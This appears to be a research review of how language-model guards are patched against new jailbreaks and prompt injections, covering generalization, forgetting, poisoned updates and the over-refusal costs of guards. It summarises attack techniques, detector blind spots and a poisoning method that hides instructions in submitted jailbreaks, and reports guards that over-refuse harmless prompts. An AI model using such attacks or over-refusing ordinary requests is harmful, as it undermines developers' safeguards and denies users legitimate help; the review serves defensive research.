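Two features of the test probably make the fine-tuned guard look better than it would in use. First, its harmless training prompts also came from WildChat, which the original guard had probably never trained on. As the researchers acknowledge, some of the benefit may come from familiarity with WildChat, so users who write other kinds of prompts might see more refusals. Second, the WildChat prompts had been filtered to remove inappropriate content. This excludes many of the users a hasty patch is most likely to harm, such as a novelist whose violent scene resembles a role-play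 jailbreak.

The source of the harmless prompts can matter a great deal. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of several jailbreak detectors to wrongly flag 5% of prompts from a curated collection of instructions. One detector then flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of prompts from real users, depending on the language model. Thresholds transferred better between WildChat and another collection of real prompts. So WildChat was a sensible choice for the benchmark, though a company would do better to use its own traffic.

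### How new were the unseen variants?

The developer in the benchmark learns of all six strategies at once. For fine-tuning, Peng and colleagues combined every example and generated variant into one set of roughly 5,000 to 6,000 jailbreaks and trained the guard on it once. "One example per strategy" therefore means five or six examples in total. The experiment does not show what happens when a developer patches jailbreaks one at a time, which is closer to how they turn up in practice.

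Pooling the strategies also makes some of the variants less new than they appear, because the training set already contains similar techniques from other strategies. The PAIR variant disguises its wording with translation, misspellings and random characters, and the familiar version of ReNeLLM uses the same kinds of change. The Crescendo variant encodes its messages, and although the training set doesn't include those particular codes, it does include encoded text from the cipher strategy.

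This may well be realistic, because people who write jailbreaks borrow from one another, but it leaves open how the guard would handle a variant whose new part resembled nothing in the training set. The benchmark also never holds out an entire strategy. The 93.6% figure therefore provides evidence about modified versions of known jailbreaks, but little evidence about how the guard would handle a seventh strategy.

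The attacks in the test also don't adapt to the patch. In PAIR and Crescendo, a language model normally sends a prompt and uses the reply to choose its next one. Here, the researchers generated the test prompts in advance and measured how many got through the updated defences. They note that an attacker who knows how the response system works might design a jailbreak around its weaknesses, and they leave that question to future research.

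### Jailbreaks of an unfamiliar kind

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) left entire jailbreak methods out of the training data for some tests. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts made with 35 methods and ran them on five open models. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict whether each attempt would succeed. When the test included only methods from the training data, accuracy was above 80% for three of the models and at least 70% for the other two.

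For the harder test, Kirch and colleagues trained probes on nine of the ten most successful methods and tested them on the tenth. Mean accuracy was usually below 70%, and probes often did worse than random guessing. Only a Mistral model without safety fine-tuning gave consistently better results. They conclude that different jailbreaks work through different mechanisms inside the model. They also found that shifting the models' activations in the directions the probes associated with success or failure made the models more or less likely to comply. The probes had evidently found features that affect behaviour, but those features were often specific to a type of attack.

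A guard has an easier task than these probes. It can block a jailbreak that would have failed anyway, so it only needs to recognise that a prompt is an attack. A probe that cannot predict whether an unfamiliar method will work might still provide a useful warning that the prompt is unusual.

Tehabsim and colleagues tested detectors on that easier task, using twelve families of published jailbreaks, four open models and a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts. One detector was a simple probe trained on 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts, none of them from the twelve families. It detected between 40% and 71% of jailbreaks on average, depending on the model. Apparently a detector can still pick up much of what makes a request harmful when the wrapper is new.

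Despite those averages, the same probe caught essentially none of the attacks from the SAA family on three of the four models. These attacks add a fixed template and an automatically optimised string of characters to the request. Another detector, MTK, caught 11.2% of a varied set of SAA attacks on Llama-2. It caught 93.5% when the researchers removed the strings and left everything else in place, so the strings caused most of the misses.

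A simple filter that flags improbable text caught every SAA attack on three of the models, which the more sophisticated detectors could not do. It did so even at a strict threshold meant to flag only 1% of harmless prompts. But across all twelve families, it caught only 12% to 25% of jailbreaks on average, even at the looser 5% threshold. The text patterns in the rapid response benchmark had a similar strength and weakness. A narrow filter can be a good first patch for one attack, but developers can't count on it to stop the next one.

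### Teaching a detector one more family

The obvious remedy for a missed family of attacks is to add examples of it. MTK makes this easy to study because it compares each prompt's representation inside the language model with a bank of 1,600 reference prompts, half harmless and half malicious. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the malicious references with prompts built like SAA attacks, none of which appeared in the test, and reset the threshold. As a control, they instead replaced the same 200 with ordinary malicious prompts. The table shows the percentage of attacks detected.

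| Language model | SAA: before | SAA: control | SAA: with SAA references | Other families: before | Other families: control | Other families: with SAA references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 70.6 | 61.0 | 55.5 | 56.4 |
| Llama-3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 100 | 78.5 | 78.9 | 72.7 |
| Mistral | 43.8 | 35.7 | 32.4 | 47.2 | 41.7 | 9.5 |
| Vicuna | 1.1 | 0.9 | 100 | 56.3 | 55.9 | 49.2 |

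On Llama-3 and Vicuna, the patch raised detection of SAA from about 1% or less to 100%, while detection of the other eleven families fell by six or seven percentage points. On Llama-2, detection of the other families fell no more than it did in the control. Learning SAA didn't improve detection of the other families in any of the four cases. The fine-tuned guard in the rapid response benchmark likewise improved only on the kinds of attack it had learned.

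On Mistral, the same change made the detector worse at everything, including SAA. MTK flags a prompt when its nearest references form a different pattern from the nearest references of harmless prompts. It does not simply measure how closely a prompt resembles known attacks, so adding examples of an attack can have unexpected effects. A developer would need to test the patch on each language model, because success on one is weak evidence that it will work on another.

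How many new attacks a guard catches also depends on where the developer sets the threshold. On Llama-2, before any change to the references, MTK caught 11.4% of SAA attacks while flagging 5.4% of harmless prompts. At a threshold that flagged 7.6% of harmless prompts, it caught every SAA attack, because the ones it had missed scored just below the first threshold. A guard can therefore appear to have learned nothing about a new attack when it is close to blocking it. The added false alarms are still a serious drawback, since the lower threshold would wrongly flag 22,000 more prompts per million harmless ones.

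### Does relatedness work as it does for images?

For jailbreaks as for images, a patch helps most against attacks that alter the input in a similar way. Training image classifiers on ℓ∞ attacks, for example, helped against ℓ2 changes but not against warping. Vision researchers can sometimes predict whether protection will carry over from the limits on each perturbation, as Croce and Hein did. Jailbreaks have no such limits to calculate with, and a guard may process two jailbreaks differently when they look alike to a person, or similarly when they look different.

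How well a guard generalizes also depends on the detector. On Llama-2, Tehabsim and colleagues found that MTK caught 11.4% of SAA attacks, while GradSafe, which compares a prompt's gradients with those of known unsafe prompts, caught 81.2% at the same nominal false-alarm rate. Both detectors had only ordinary malicious prompts for comparison, but SAA attacks were similar enough to these for GradSafe to catch most of them. Developers therefore probably have to measure how far a patch generalizes for the particular guard they use.

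Dabas and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*. They hypothesize that new jailbreaks mostly recombine old skills, such as adopting a persona or splitting a request into parts. They extracted skills from 32 papers on attacks, reduced them to a smaller dictionary of basic ones, and found that they could describe later attacks as combinations of a few earlier skills. The descriptions improved as the dictionary covered more skills. Models trained on varied combinations of these skills resisted unseen attacks better, and covering more skills helped more than just adding data.

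If this hypothesis is right, a developer should try to collect different kinds of jailbreak before collecting many examples of each, and should generate combinations of them as well as close copies. The fine-tuned guard's success on variants that borrowed from other strategies fits the hypothesis. But describing an attack in terms of old skills is easier than detecting it. For example, "disguise the request" could describe a cipher, a rare language or an optimised string of characters, but a guard that had learned to detect the first might miss the other two. The hypothesis is most useful if the skills are specific enough for a guard to recognise them in new combinations.

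### Proliferation in a commercial guard

Rapid response has since moved into commercial use. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the framework in its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system that Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company, has used since April 2026 to update its guard against threats that arrived one after another.

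Sangfor's staff supply a description of each new jailbreak technique and at least 30 examples. A language model infers rewriting rules from these, such as the vocabulary and sentence structure that turn a modern request into classical Chinese. The system then applies the rules to requests in ten categories of harm and to harmless requests, producing about 4,000 training examples. The harmless half addresses a weakness in the earlier benchmark, where only the jailbreaks were written in an unusual way. When a guard is trained on both harmful and harmless requests in classical Chinese, it has to learn that the style itself is acceptable.

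Further checks remove malformed or wrongly labelled examples and make sure all ten categories appear. The system then tests the current guard eight times on each remaining example. It counts an example as hard if the guard is ever wrong or its average confidence is 80% or less. The next training set includes every hard example and a smaller number of easy ones, with proportionally more easy examples of the label the guard already handles well.

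Keeping the easy examples was important. On prompts about gambling, training only on the hard examples, which the guard had misclassified, gave an F1 score of 90.1, compared with 98.6 for the mixture of hard and easy examples. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts that the guard catches with the share of flagged prompts that are actually harmful, and a perfect score is 100. The mixture contained only 2,740 examples but did slightly better than the full set of 4,000, which scored 97.3.

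The following table gives F1 scores for six threats, in the order Sangfor patched them. Three are jailbreak techniques, and three are kinds of harmful content that the guard had not previously covered.

| Threat | Original guard | Just before its own patch | Just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| False claims about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
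| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Requests disguised in mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

Before the last five threats received their own patches, earlier patches had already raised the scores on them by 3 to 11 points. Each threat's own patch then added 11 to 74 points. Patching other threats evidently helped the guard somewhat, but not nearly enough to make the next patch unnecessary.

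The patches generalized to prompts from outside Sangfor's own data that used the same technique. For each of the three jailbreak techniques, Ming and colleagues reproduced a published attack and left it out of training. The patch for classical Chinese raised the score on the corresponding attack from 74.8 to 94.0, and the patch for mathematical symbols raised the score on its corresponding attack from 77.3 to 92.4. These tests are more convincing than the ones on Sangfor's own traffic because the prompts came from someone else's version of the technique.

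A guard can get a better F1 score while blocking few additional attacks. The original guard caught 97.4% of harmful role-play prompts but also flagged 66.9% of harmless ones, because it treated role-play itself as a sign of an attack. The final version caught 97.7% of the harmful prompts and flagged 1.7% of the harmless ones, so almost all of the improvement came from blocking fewer ordinary users. Proliferating harmless examples can therefore undo the kind of over-refusal that proliferating jailbreaks alone might cause.

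Between April and June 2026, the system successfully patched 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data. The models that write the examples are weak in such languages, and Sangfor's staff took over after two failed rounds. A developer can proliferate an attack only if its language models can imitate it. A guard may share those models' weaknesses, so the attacks it handles worst may also be the hardest to proliferate.

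Sangfor requires a person to confirm each threat before the system generates any data. Ming and colleagues accept the delay because this check makes the system harder to corrupt. Huang and colleagues showed that doctored jailbreak reports can make a retrained guard block harmless prompts or miss dangerous ones, because proliferation generates more examples of whatever the reports contain. A method that learns a whole class from one example gives that example great influence, so a person should check it before the guard is trained on it.

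## Does a language model defence forget old jailbreaks when it learns new ones?

The best evidence suggests that a language model defence forgets little if the developer keeps training it on old attacks, although most of the tests are easier than those in vision research. Developers need to know this if they patch a defence often, as with Sangfor's guard, which Ming and colleagues followed through six updates. Image classifiers can forget a great deal. In experiments by Dai and colleagues, one update on warped pictures lowered a classifier's accuracy under ℓ2 attack by 24 points. Checking for the same problem in language models requires patching a defence several times in a row and then testing the earlier attacks again, which few studies do properly.

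### Nine rounds of prompt injection

The most direct test concerns prompt injection, an attack closely related to jailbreaking. The attacker puts instructions into text that a language model will read, such as a web page or an email, to make the model follow them instead of its operator's. In *COPA*, Sood, Gungor and Rosing (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to resist nine kinds of injection one after another. They froze the model's original weights and trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, for 30 steps on each kind.

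During each round, the model also trained on attacks from earlier rounds. The researchers kept a store of 60 examples, each with a safe and an unsafe answer, and scored every example by its margin:

margin = log π(safe answer) − log π(unsafe answer)

Here π is the probability that the current model gives to an answer. A low or negative margin means that the attack still works or nearly works. The chance of replaying an example is proportional to exp(−margin/η), where η controls how strongly the system favours low-margin examples. With η = 1, the system is about seven times as likely to replay an example with a margin of 0 as one with a margin of 2. It recalculates the margins before each round because an attack that the model resisted in round two may work again by round six.

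To measure forgetting, let m(i, j) be the share of attacks of kind j that the model resists after learning kind i. With T kinds in total, backward transfer is

BWT = (1/(T − 1)) × sum over j < T of [ m(T, j) − m(j, j) ]

The forgetting measure compares the model's resistance to each earlier attack at the end of the sequence with its resistance just after it learned that attack. A negative value means forgetting. Average performance is the share of attacks the model resists across all kinds learned so far, averaged over the nine rounds.

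| Version | Successful attacks | Backward transfer | Average performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA, replay weighted by margin | 3.5% | +2.8 points | 85.0% |
| Replay with equal chances | 16.3% | +0.3 points | 60.0% |
| DPO instead of GRPO | 33.5% | −23.1 points | 62.6% |

Equal-chance replay caused no net forgetting as measured by backward transfer, yet its average performance was 25 points lower than COPA's. Backward transfer compares only two moments, so it does not detect when a defence weakens in the middle of the sequence and recovers by the end. According to Sood and colleagues, equal-chance replay weakened in this way. That would be a failure in a deployed system, since attackers can use an old injection in any week when it works.

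The training method affected forgetting more than the replay rule did. COPA uses GRPO, in which the model writes several new answers to each attack, an automatic judge marks them safe or unsafe, and training favours the answers that scored above the group's average. DPO trains on stored pairs of answers instead. With DPO, the model lost 23 points on earlier attacks, about as much as the image classifier lost in its first update. The researchers attribute this to DPO fitting the model too closely to the current attack, whereas GRPO keeps correcting the model's current mistakes.

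COPA's small gain on old attacks did not appear on every model; backward transfer ranged from −5.2 to +2.8 points across Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. Sood and colleagues also gave the Llama model exam questions to check its ordinary use. It answered 31.0% of one set correctly, up from 30.0% before any defence training, and 34.0% of another, up from 33.2%. The starting scores were so low that the training had little to damage, and exam questions do not test whether a model has started refusing harmless requests.

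### Guards that learn from incoming prompts

In the COPA experiment, the researchers decided when a new kind of attack had arrived. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, tried to automate that decision with a guard that notices when a prompt is unlike its training data. The guard, built on the small language model GPT-2, turns each prompt x into a list of numbers f(x). It then measures how far f(x) lies from the average safe prompt and the average unsafe prompt, using the Mahalanobis distance:

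d_c(x) = √[ (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c) ]

The class c is either safe or unsafe, μ_c is the average of that class in the training data, and Σ is the covariance of the numbers. Dividing by Σ scales each gap by how much prompts typically vary in that direction, so a gap of 4 counts as 1 where they vary by 4, but as 8 where they vary by 0.5. The guard flags a prompt as unfamiliar if its distance to the nearer average is greater than that of 99% of the training prompts.

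The guard flagged 95.5% of attacks across ten types of jailbreak. Its precision of 96.8% implies that it also flagged about 33 of 954 plainly worded prompts. The task was easier than it would be for a public chatbot, because the ordinary training prompts were all shorter than 100 characters, to match the questions that customers ask a toll-road company. The guard may have detected some jailbreaks by their length alone. It had also been trained on 17,176 jailbreaks from another collection as examples of unfamiliar text.

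Yang and colleagues then trained a LoRA adapter on the flagged jailbreaks, one prompt at a time. The guard typically needed two prompts to reach its best detection rate for a new type, though one type took 38. Its F1 score on the plainly worded prompts (640 unsafe and 314 safe) stayed at about 85%, changing by at most 0.4 points.

However, they restarted from the original guard for each type of jailbreak, so these figures measure how well the guard retained its original training, not earlier patches. In a further run, they taught one guard all ten types in sequence, and it detected 100% of each. But they tested each type just after the guard learned it, so their conclusion that the guard remembers earlier attacks goes beyond their evidence.

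Also, a guard updated only on jailbreaks could reach 100% detection by learning to block everything. This may have happened when Yang and colleagues retrained all of the guard's weights instead of an adapter. The retrained guard detected every jailbreak, and its F1 score on plain prompts was 80.0% or 80.1%, whichever jailbreak type it had learned. If F1 here measures how well the guard finds unsafe prompts, a guard that blocked all 954 plain prompts would score 80.3%. The ten-type run may have the same problem, because its results cover only jailbreaks.

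Piet and colleagues avoided this problem with their weekly detector by training it on harmless prompts too and holding its false alarm rate fixed. Their test is also much longer, with roughly 40 updates, each using every prompt collected so far. By the end, they had collected 23,550 prompts, 19,650 of them harmless. The detector still caught 99.7% of jailbreaks in the last month.

The researchers did not retest old jailbreaks separately. But they sampled most of each week's jailbreaks partly by popularity, so popular old ones kept reappearing, and a detector that had forgotten them would have missed them. This is reasonable evidence against severe forgetting, at least of popular jailbreaks.

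After a first month of human labels, the detector trained on its own labels, and this worked as well as having people label everything. Self-labelling worked much worse when people labelled only the first week. The table shows the percentage of jailbreaks caught at a false alarm rate of 0.3%.

| Labels used for retraining | Weekly | Monthly | Every two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.6 |
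| The detector's own labels | 97.3 | 95.6 | 95.5 |
| No retraining | 95.5 | 95.5 | 95.5 |

Retraining on its own labels did not help the detector when it started weak and was rarely updated. Another design used less compute by training only a final layer on top of a frozen model. With its own labels, it did worse than with no updates, catching 95.6% of jailbreaks instead of 96.4% at a false alarm rate of 1%. With human labels, it caught 99.9%, so the frozen model could evidently support a good detector and the errors came from the labels.

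Training only on the prompts that the detector classified with the least confidence also removed the benefit. With half of the data, it caught 97.8% of jailbreaks at a 1% false alarm rate, slightly fewer than the 98.0% it caught without retraining. COPA also concentrates on difficult cases but succeeds, probably because its examples have known answers, whereas a detector is most likely to mislabel the prompts it classifies with the least confidence.

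A sudden change in attacks would be a harder test of self-labelling. Piet and colleagues tested the weekly detector on two kinds of machine-generated jailbreak that were absent from the data, and it caught only 10% and 14% of those that produced harmful answers. If such attacks had appeared in its traffic, it would have labelled most of them harmless and then trained on those wrong labels. Active monitoring, which tests a suspicious wrapper with other forbidden requests, caught 51% and 79%, so it could correct some of the labels.

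### Restarting from the original model

A developer can avoid the gradual loss that comes from repeated updates by retraining from the original model each time. In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025), the defender is a version of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had already trained to resist jailbreaks. An attacking model draws on ten jailbreak papers to write new jailbreaks and learns from those that succeed. The defender is then trained to refuse all the successful jailbreaks collected so far, with 20,000 ordinary conversations added to the training data. The next round starts again from the original defender and uses the larger collection of jailbreaks.

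The process ran for two rounds, in which the average success rate of six known attacks fell from 15.0% to 0.2% and then to 0.0%. Almost all of the improvement came from one attack, which disguises requests as code and had worked 68.5% of the time. The other five had succeeded at most 4% of the time against the original defender, so it had little newly learned resistance to them that it could lose.

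The attacking model was a harder test. It had eight attempts at each of 100 forbidden requests, and against the original defender it succeeded at least once on 73% of them. After the defender's first retraining, this fell to 4%. Further training of the attacker raised the rate to 9%, and the defender's second retraining lowered it to 7%. Nobody ran the first-round attacker against the second-round defender, which would have been the clearest check for forgetting.

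The defender became less helpful on some tasks, although its average score over 11 standard tests barely changed (56.2% to 56.3%). Accuracy fell from 75.4% to 68.5% on school mathematics problems, from 57.2% to 50.6% on one programming test, and from 60.1% to 54.1% on following precise instructions. Gains on another programming test and on recognising hate speech offset these losses. To limit over-refusal, Wang and colleagues trained the defender on a standard set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, but they do not report how often it refused harmless requests afterwards. They warn that more rounds could still cause serious forgetting.

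### Rules and examples outside the model

Some defences store lessons from past attacks as text and leave the model's weights unchanged. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Hu and Hooi, 2026) describes one that uses a list of rules. When a jailbreak succeeds, a language model writes a rule describing the wrapper, such as "nested role-play", and what to refuse. For each new prompt, the system labels the wrapper, retrieves at most two matching rules, and then decides whether to answer, refuse gently or refuse outright.

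Learning a new rule cannot overwrite an old one the way training overwrites weights. The system also learns quickly: when attacks came in batches of 20, it usually had the rules it needed after the first batch, and the attacks' success rate then fell close to zero. Over a whole run of CodeChameleon, a jailbreak that disguises requests as code, the success rate against Qwen2.5-7B fell from 57.0% to 1.4%. The model's accuracy on general knowledge questions fell from 68.7% to 66.8%.

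These results do not test memory across several kinds of attack, because the test for each kind started with an empty list of rules. The only test with rules from all four kinds used harmless prompts, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer process. Qwen2.5-7B refused 3.6% of these prompts with an empty list and 9.6% with the full list, although Hu and Hooi state in their abstract that over-refusal does not increase as the memory grows. They attribute the refusals to the labelling step, which mistakes harmless prompts for attacks, rather than to the number of rules. But a wrong label does little harm when there are no rules to retrieve, and each new rule gives it another chance to cause a refusal.

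The system also needs to retrieve only the relevant rules. When Hu and Hooi gave the model every rule at once, it often failed to refuse jailbreaks, apparently because it could not tell which rules applied. The system discards duplicates and keeps at most four rules per type of wrapper, but it can keep adding types, and it cannot resolve conflicts between rules or retire old ones. An old rule may therefore stay in the list but protect no one because the system does not retrieve it.

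*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) directly compared storing examples outside the model's weights with updating the weights. The defender, Qwen3-8B, had to obey a set of rules while another model tried to talk it into breaking them. The attacker changed its approach as the defender improved. The defender worked through five groups of 20 scenarios. One version kept past examples in its prompt, while others trained an adapter with one of three reinforcement learning methods.

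Keeping examples as text in the prompt did not prevent forgetting. The version that relied on them lost 8.9 points on earlier groups of attacks, compared with 4.2 to 8.3 points for the trained versions. It ended up resisting 24.1% of attacks, fewer than the 27.2% that the model resisted with no learning. The trained versions ended up resisting between 43.9% and 75.2%. Newer examples may have displaced the older ones or changed how the model used them.

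The amounts of forgetting are less certain. Fallah and colleagues subtract the final score on each group from the best score since the model learned it. This difference can't be negative, so random variation between tests will look like forgetting. The gap between 8.9 and 8.3 points is well within their margins of error. But two of the three training methods, at 4.2 and 5.4 points, clearly forgot less than the version with examples in its prompt.

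### Poisoned updates

Attackers write many of the prompts that these defences learn from, so they can try to corrupt the next update. Huang and colleagues tested this against rapid response with Llama Guard 4. Their attacker could submit jailbreaks but could not alter the harmless training prompts or any labels. Instructions hidden in the submitted jailbreaks made the proliferation model write training examples of the attacker's choosing. Each submission produced about three examples, so 18 doctored jailbreaks supplied roughly 1% of the 6,000 examples used for training.

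The attack can make a guard block harmless prompts about a chosen subject. After poisoning aimed at professional law, the guard blocked 98% of harmless legal questions. Across five target subjects, it wrongly blocked an average of 77.8% of harmless prompts, compared with 4.7% for other subjects. A developer who checked only the overall false alarm rate might miss the problem because the errors are concentrated in the target subject.

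Huang and colleagues also trained the guard to treat an innocent topic as a sign of safety. Jailbreaks that mentioned the topic then got through up to 96% of the time, even when they used a strategy the guard had just been trained to block. Ordinary retests would not reveal this, because the guard still blocked the same jailbreaks when they didn't mention the topic.

Replay could make such damage last, because a developer who trains on every past example will also train on the poisoned ones until somebody finds and removes them. If the defence is a list of written rules, an attacker may be able to get a bad rule added, but a person can read the list and delete that rule, which is much easier than finding the effect of 18 jailbreaks in a guard's weights.

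### Why language defences may forget less, and when they might not

Replay takes less computation for text than for images. To replay an old attack, Dai and colleagues had to generate new altered images against the current classifier throughout training, whereas a language model developer can reuse a stored prompt. COPA needed only 60 stored examples. Sangfor's guard has 1.7 billion parameters, and a model of that size is small enough to retrain often on a large archive.

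The experiments support this explanation only in part. Sood and colleagues compared two kinds of replay in COPA but didn't test it without replay. They also ran other defences through the same sequence without COPA's replay. All of these forgot, and the strongest lost about nine points, but they differed from COPA in other ways as well.

Vision researchers test an old attack by running it again on the updated classifier, so the attack can exploit any new weakness. Most of the language studies test the same kind of fixed prompts they trained on, which makes the tests easier to pass. A defence could pass even if an attacker could still get through by using the old method to write new prompts. In the CLaaS experiment, where the attacker did write new prompts, even the best method lost 4.2 points despite replaying recent conversations. This is consistent with fixed prompts hiding some forgetting,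 but the system also dropped old conversations from its store, which may explain some of the loss.

Leaving the main model fixed protects that model, but a separate guard can still forget. The strongest method compared with COPA was apparently Llama Guard, a separate guard, and it forgot more than the main model with COPA's adapter. No study here updated a guard and a main model on the same sequence of attacks with the same replay, so the benefit of separating them is plausible but has not been fairly tested.

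There is better evidence that retraining the main model can weaken it. In *MetaDefense* (2025), the attacker controls the fine-tuning of a small Qwen model on a news classification task. With ordinary fine-tuning, 41.4% of jailbreaks succeeded after 20 passes through the data and 74.3% after 100. A developer's training should do less harm than an attacker's, but the result shows that a model's refusals can keep weakening long after it has learned the new task. Fallah and colleagues also cite earlier work in which larger language models forgot more than smaller ones.

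Replacing the main model with a new release could bring back old jailbreaks even if the guard stays the same. An adapter like COPA's fits only the weights it was trained with, so the developer has to train another. Detectors that read a model's activations also need rebuilding, and a repair that works for one model may not work for the next. Tehabsim and colleagues tried a patch that improved detection on three language models but made it worse on a fourth.

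A guard that reads only prompts can stay the same when the developer changes the main model, but the new model may be vulnerable to different prompts. *JailMeter* found that some small models resisted jailbreaks only because they could not follow the instructions, which a more capable successor might manage. Piet and colleagues allow their detector to label failed jailbreaks as harmless, and their monitor mostly ignores them, since the current model already resists them. That is sensible until the developer changes the model. The sequential studies all kept the same main model throughout each run, so they provide no direct evidence on how often changing it lets old jailbreaks return. A developer can check before release by running its whole archive of jailbreaks against the new model, including those that failed on the old one.

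## What do repeated patches cost ordinary users?

Testing a patched guard on an archive of old jailbreaks shows which attacks it still misses, but not how many harmless requests it now blocks. That number depends both on how well the guard distinguishes attacks from ordinary requests and on how cautious the developer has made it.

### Stricter thresholds and better classifiers

A guard blocks requests that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. Training a better classifier moves the scores of attacks and harmless requests further apart, which can reduce both kinds of error.

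Suppose the scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of attacks follow a bell curve of the same width with an average of 4. The table shows what happens if the developer lowers the threshold, or instead improves the guard so that attacks average 5.

| Guard | Threshold | Attacks missed | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
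| Original | 3.09 | 18% | 0.1% |
| Stricter threshold | 2.33 | 5% | 1% |
| Better classifier | 3.09 | 3% | 0.1% |

The stricter threshold stops most of the attacks that used to get through, but it also blocks ten times as many harmless requests as before. The better classifier stops slightly more attacks than the stricter threshold does, without blocking any more harmless requests than before.

Readers need both error rates to tell which kind of change a developer has made. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained guard diverted about 85% fewer biology requests from Claude Fable 5 in the company's own tests. Anthropic checked that the guard still generally caught dangerous requests but published no miss rate. The guard may have become better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones, more lenient, or both.

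Developers may also set a strict threshold deliberately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the guard blocks even though they are probably harmless. With this margin, a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the guard should unlock one of these requests rather than something dangerous. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that it would frustrate users.

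### Rare attacks and stacked filters

Even an accurate guard will mostly block innocent people if attacks are rare. Suppose that one request in 100,000 is an attack, and that a guard catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests. Out of 100,000 requests, it stops 0.99 attacks on average and blocks about 100 harmless requests. In general,

harmless requests blocked per attack stopped = f × (1 − p) / (c × p)

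where p is the share of requests that are attacks, c the share of attacks the guard catches, and f the share of harmless requests it flags. Here the answer is about 101. Catching every attack would only lower it to 100, while halving f would halve it.

Blocking a hundred innocent requests may be justified to stop someone who wants to build a chemical weapon, but not to stop someone who wants the model to swear. At that ratio, about 99% of flagged requests are innocent, so banning an account after a single flag is risky.

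Now suppose that the developer responds to each new jailbreak by adding another filter. If twenty filters each wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless requests, independently of one another, the share that at least one of them flags is

1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁰ ≈ 2%

That is close to the worst case. If all twenty filters made their mistakes on the same requests, the total would stay at 0.1%. The mistakes of filters for unrelated jailbreaks probably overlap less, because one filter might react to encoded text and another to role-play.

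A single retrained guard can avoid this buildup of false alarms because it has only one threshold. If the developer resets that threshold after each update, as Peng and colleagues did, the false alarm rate can stay at 0.1% whether the guard has been trained on one jailbreak or twenty.

However, repeated patches can still have drawbacks when the false alarm rate is fixed. If a new jailbreak looks a lot like ordinary requests, a guard that isn't allowed to flag more of those requests will miss more attacks. A developer who finds that unacceptable will raise the limit, and false alarms will start to accumulate again. They also accumulate if the developer leaves old emergency filters running beside the retrained guard, or adds a separate guard for each new subject. And the limit only holds for requests like those in the sample, so the overall rate can stay at 0.1% while the errors move from one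 group of users to another.

Guards can also work in sequence, with a second guard checking only what the first one flags. If the system blocks a request only when both guards flag it, adding the second guard reduces false alarms. Anthropic's current design relies on this, but its first version did not.

### Training a guard from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described guards that Anthropic trains from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In a version aimed at chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. The permitted list includes school chemistry, the chemistry of cooking, and some crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as making a fake ID, because they are outside this guard's scope.

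The training works as follows:

1. A language model that has not learned to refuse writes requests for each category on the lists, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Other steps translate and paraphrase this text, or rewrite it in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. The developers add harmless requests collected from contractors and train two guards, one that reads the user's input and one that reads the model's output.

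After each token (a word or part of a word) the model writes, the output guard estimates whether the full answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate crosses the threshold. Users can therefore read the answer as the model writes it, but a false alarm at any one of the hundreds of tokens in a harmless answer will cut it off.

The permitted list improved security as well as convenience. Training on examples generated from it increased robustness by more than 40%, even compared with a guard that already had a fixed pool of harmless text. Sharma and colleagues think these examples help the guard learn the boundary between harmful and harmless text. A guard that better recognizes harmless chemistry can use a stricter threshold without blocking more of it. In early experiments, they could also reduce false alarms by expanding the permitted list to include topics the previous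 version had over-refused, then retraining.

The two guards' thresholds were chosen by trying many combinations and keeping the one that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits. The guards could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate on longer WildChat conversations and at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal. They could also wrongly flag at most 5% of single WildChat prompts.

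### What the first version cost

The best-known results for Constitutional Classifiers come from different versions of the system. The prototype was meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get it to answer ten forbidden questions with one jailbreak. About 183 people made serious attempts, over an estimated 4,720 hours, and no reported jailbreak produced all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

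An improved version, trained only to block chemical weapons content, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%. Sharma and colleagues tested it with automatically generated jailbreaks, whose success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. When they applied the improved method to the prototype's wider range of weapons, the false alarm rate was about 1.74%. The chemical version's small rise in refusals is therefore probably due partly to its narrower task.

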